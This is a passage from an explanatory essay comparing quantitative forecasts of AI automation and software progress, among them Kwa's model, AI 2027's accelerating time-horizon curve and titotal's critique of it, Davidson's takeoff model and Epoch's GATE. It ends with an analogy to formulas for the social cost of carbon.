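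One of the AI Futures modellers replied that the probability Kwa's model gave to 99% automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model's output suggested. The modeller accepted Kwa's simpler way of combining labour and computing power, in which unlimited labour gives unlimited progress, but only because the ratio between the two changes at most a hundredfold in Kwa's runs. In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually does all the coding and the ratio changes much more, so the same simplification would distort the results.

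Kwa and the modeller disagreed most about the data. Kwa would replace the time horizon with direct measurements of uplift, or how much more work people get done with AI. In his equations, an uplift of 1.6 means that AI does 37.5% of the tasks. If the share was 20% a year earlier and effective compute grew 13-fold in between, 1/v is 2.9, close to the middle of his range. The modeller doubted that uplift data would narrow the forecast much, because there is so little of it. For example, Kwa had taken the 1.6 from the AI Futures website, but the modeller replied that the page was out of date and the figure should have been 1.8. That change lowers 1/v to 2.2 and, at today's pace, brings 99% automation 1.7 years sooner.

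Kwa's sensitivity analysis also shows that v and β matter most. The split between labour and computing power hardly affects his predicted date, because both grow fast. A commenter who modified the model to include bottlenecks between inputs found that they delayed automation by perhaps two years, and that the shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power mattered more. Kwa says he can't test the model on earlier data, since AI did very little of the research before 2025.

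### A curve with a fixed end date

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) contains a smaller model whose main weakness is easier to see in a formula than in a simulation. The model extrapolates AI's time horizon to the point where AI becomes a superhuman coder, meaning it can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In one version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

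If the first doubling takes T0, all the doublings together take T0 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 10 · T0. A computational physicist who writes as titotal read the model's code and reported its central settings as a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. After t months it is

15 minutes · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

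The 45 months depend on the first doubling time and the 10%, and on nothing else. The starting horizon only multiplies the curve, and the horizon that a superhuman coder needs doesn't appear at all. In the original forecast, one forecaster set that requirement at 1.5 months of human work and Lifland set it at 10 years. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, the months needed to reach each requirement are:

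| Starting horizon | Time per doubling | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10% shorter each time | 29 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10% shorter each time | 45 | 45 |
| 15 minutes | constant | 45 | 73 |
| 15 nanoseconds | constant | 206 | 234 |

Making today's AI sixty billion times worse delays the 10-year horizon by eight months on the accelerating curve and by more than 13 years on the ordinary exponential. These figures leave out the full model's additional speed-up from AI helping with research, which shortens both delays.

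In the critique, titotal emphasizes this insensitivity and points out that the formula breaks down after the end date, where it gives a complex number for the horizon. The original version also put no uncertainty on the 10%, although it may be the most important number in the model. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%, which is the figure in the caption of a widely shared graph.

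Past data can't show which growth curve is right. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's measurements, each with three free parameters, and they fit almost equally well. One curve becomes infinite by 2030, while the other gives a time horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the graph did not represent typical runs of their model, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes he had found. They defended the general idea that doublings should get easier at long horizons, because going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years probably takes fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. Their reply also partly answers the nanosecond example, since they would have given fast acceleration a much lower chance if AI had started from a shorter horizon. The 10% was therefore a judgement based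 on the horizon AI had already reached. The equations don't link the two, so a user who changes the starting horizon has to know to change the 10% as well.

AI 2027 reports that a May 2025 update, which gave the 10% figure a range, moved Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029. The top of his 80% interval moved from 2039 to 2052. The later *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that some of the criticisms also helped build the AI Futures Model.

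That model still allows the horizon to become infinite. AI Futures Project reasons that if AI will one day outperform people at coding tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some date, either smoothly or in a jump. Such an infinity can be an artefact of the measure, which Ord calls a coordinate singularity. The curve leading up to it matters more for the forecast. With Kokotajlo's settings, assuming ordinary exponential growth delays the forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it has recently, the forecast is 2030 even with exponential growth.

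In the December 2025 announcement, the modellers also admit a mistake that a long-run formula would have exposed. The older model had no diminishing returns in software research before the superhuman coder, so if AI made research twice as productive, software would grow twice as fast forever. In Jones's law this means β is 0, and the modellers write that they had not realised they were assuming it. Suppose instead that β is 0.5, software normally triples every year, and AI permanently doubles the rate of progress that a given level of technology allows. Growth is twice as fast at first, but only 40% faster after one year and 11% faster after three.

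With both models at their median settings, the whole revision moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a weaker effect of AI on research before that milestone. One reason is that the old model left out diminishing returns, and another is a bug in how it interpolated AI's contribution. New parameter estimates, slower growth of staff and chips, and the addition of experiment compute each account for about one more year.

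### Models of the whole economy

Most of this work draws on Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, which includes software research, hardware research, rising spending on chips, and AI that can do only some tasks. Davidson and Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that it covers more inputs than their own later model, but that the later model treats software progress after full automation more carefully. The 2023 model's best-known result is that AI would take roughly three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

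The three years are a distance in effective compute divided by the speed of crossing it. Suppose that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, a distance of four factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the crossing takes four years. If growth speeds up steadily over that distance, from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, it takes 4 · ln 2, or 2.8 years. A formula can therefore give the time once someone has specified the speed at each point. The simulation calculates that speed from how much AI is already helping with software and chips and how much companies spend in response. Both the formula and the simulation take the distance as an input, and doubling the number of factors of ten doubles the time.

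GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, connects AI development to a model of the whole economy. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and forward-looking investors decide how much of that output to spend on more chips and research. Davidson and colleagues claim that their innovation network captures similar core dynamics analytically. The two models share the main loops, but GATE lets the automation and investment shares change, while the network condition holds them fixed. GATE also uses an elasticity of substitution below 1 instead of exactly 1.

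Fixing the investment share is probably the least serious of these simplifications. In a textbook economy where machines do all the production, people who plan ahead save a share of output equal to

(R − ρ)/(θ · R)

where R is the return on machines, ρ is people's impatience and θ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rapid growth. With ρ at 2% and θ at 2, they save 33% at a return of 6% and 48% at a return of 50%. The share levels off at 1/θ, so planning ahead changes the date of an explosion but not the threshold. This calculation takes the return as constant. People who saw an explosion coming might consume more beforehand, since they would soon be rich anyway, and that would delay it. Only a solved model such as GATE can give the length of the delay.

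No one appears to have published a comparison of the two models' outputs, so the claim that their dynamics are similar is about their structure. A simple test would be to hold the automation and investment shares constant in GATE and set the elasticity to 1. Growth should then switch from steady to explosive where the network sum passes 1. Relaxing these three restrictions one at a time would show how much each affects the result. The test would be weaker for the period after full automation, because the developers of GATE and the Full Takeoff Model do not claim that either handles that period well, according to AI Futures Project.

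### A formula for the cost of carbon

Climate economics has a precedent for such a test. Economists normally calculate the total harm from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide by running a climate-economy simulation twice, with and without the extra tonne. *A simple formula for the social cost of carbon* (van den Bijgaart, Gerlagh and Liski, 2016) derives an approximation for that harm and compares it with results from such a simulation.

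A stripped-down version shows why a formula is possible. Suppose the tonne does harm worth a fixed fraction of world output each year. Output grows at rate g, the warming from the tonne fades at rate δ, and economists discount future harm at rate R. Adding up all future years gives

total harm = first year's harm/(R − g + δ)

With R at 5%, g at 2% and δ at 1%, the total is 25 times the first year's harm. The size of the economy, the speed of growth and the discount rate affect the total through one fraction, and the rest of the simulation affects it only by changing one of those three.

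Such a formula is least reliable when those rates change over time. Economists usually tie the discount rate to growth, because richer people value an extra dollar less. If the discount rate R is 1% plus twice the growth rate, and growth stops after 50 years, the total rises from 25 to about 28 times the first year's harm. The formula uses today's growth rate throughout, so its result is 12% too low.

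Damage that gets worse with temperature is a bigger problem. An extra tonne does more harm in a hotter world, so its harm depends on how much everyone else emits, which the formula leaves out. If the harm per tonne rises by 1% a year for this reason, the total is 33 times the first year's harm instead of 25. A modeller can add the 1% to the formula, but has to get it from a projection of emissions and temperature, which the simulation produces.
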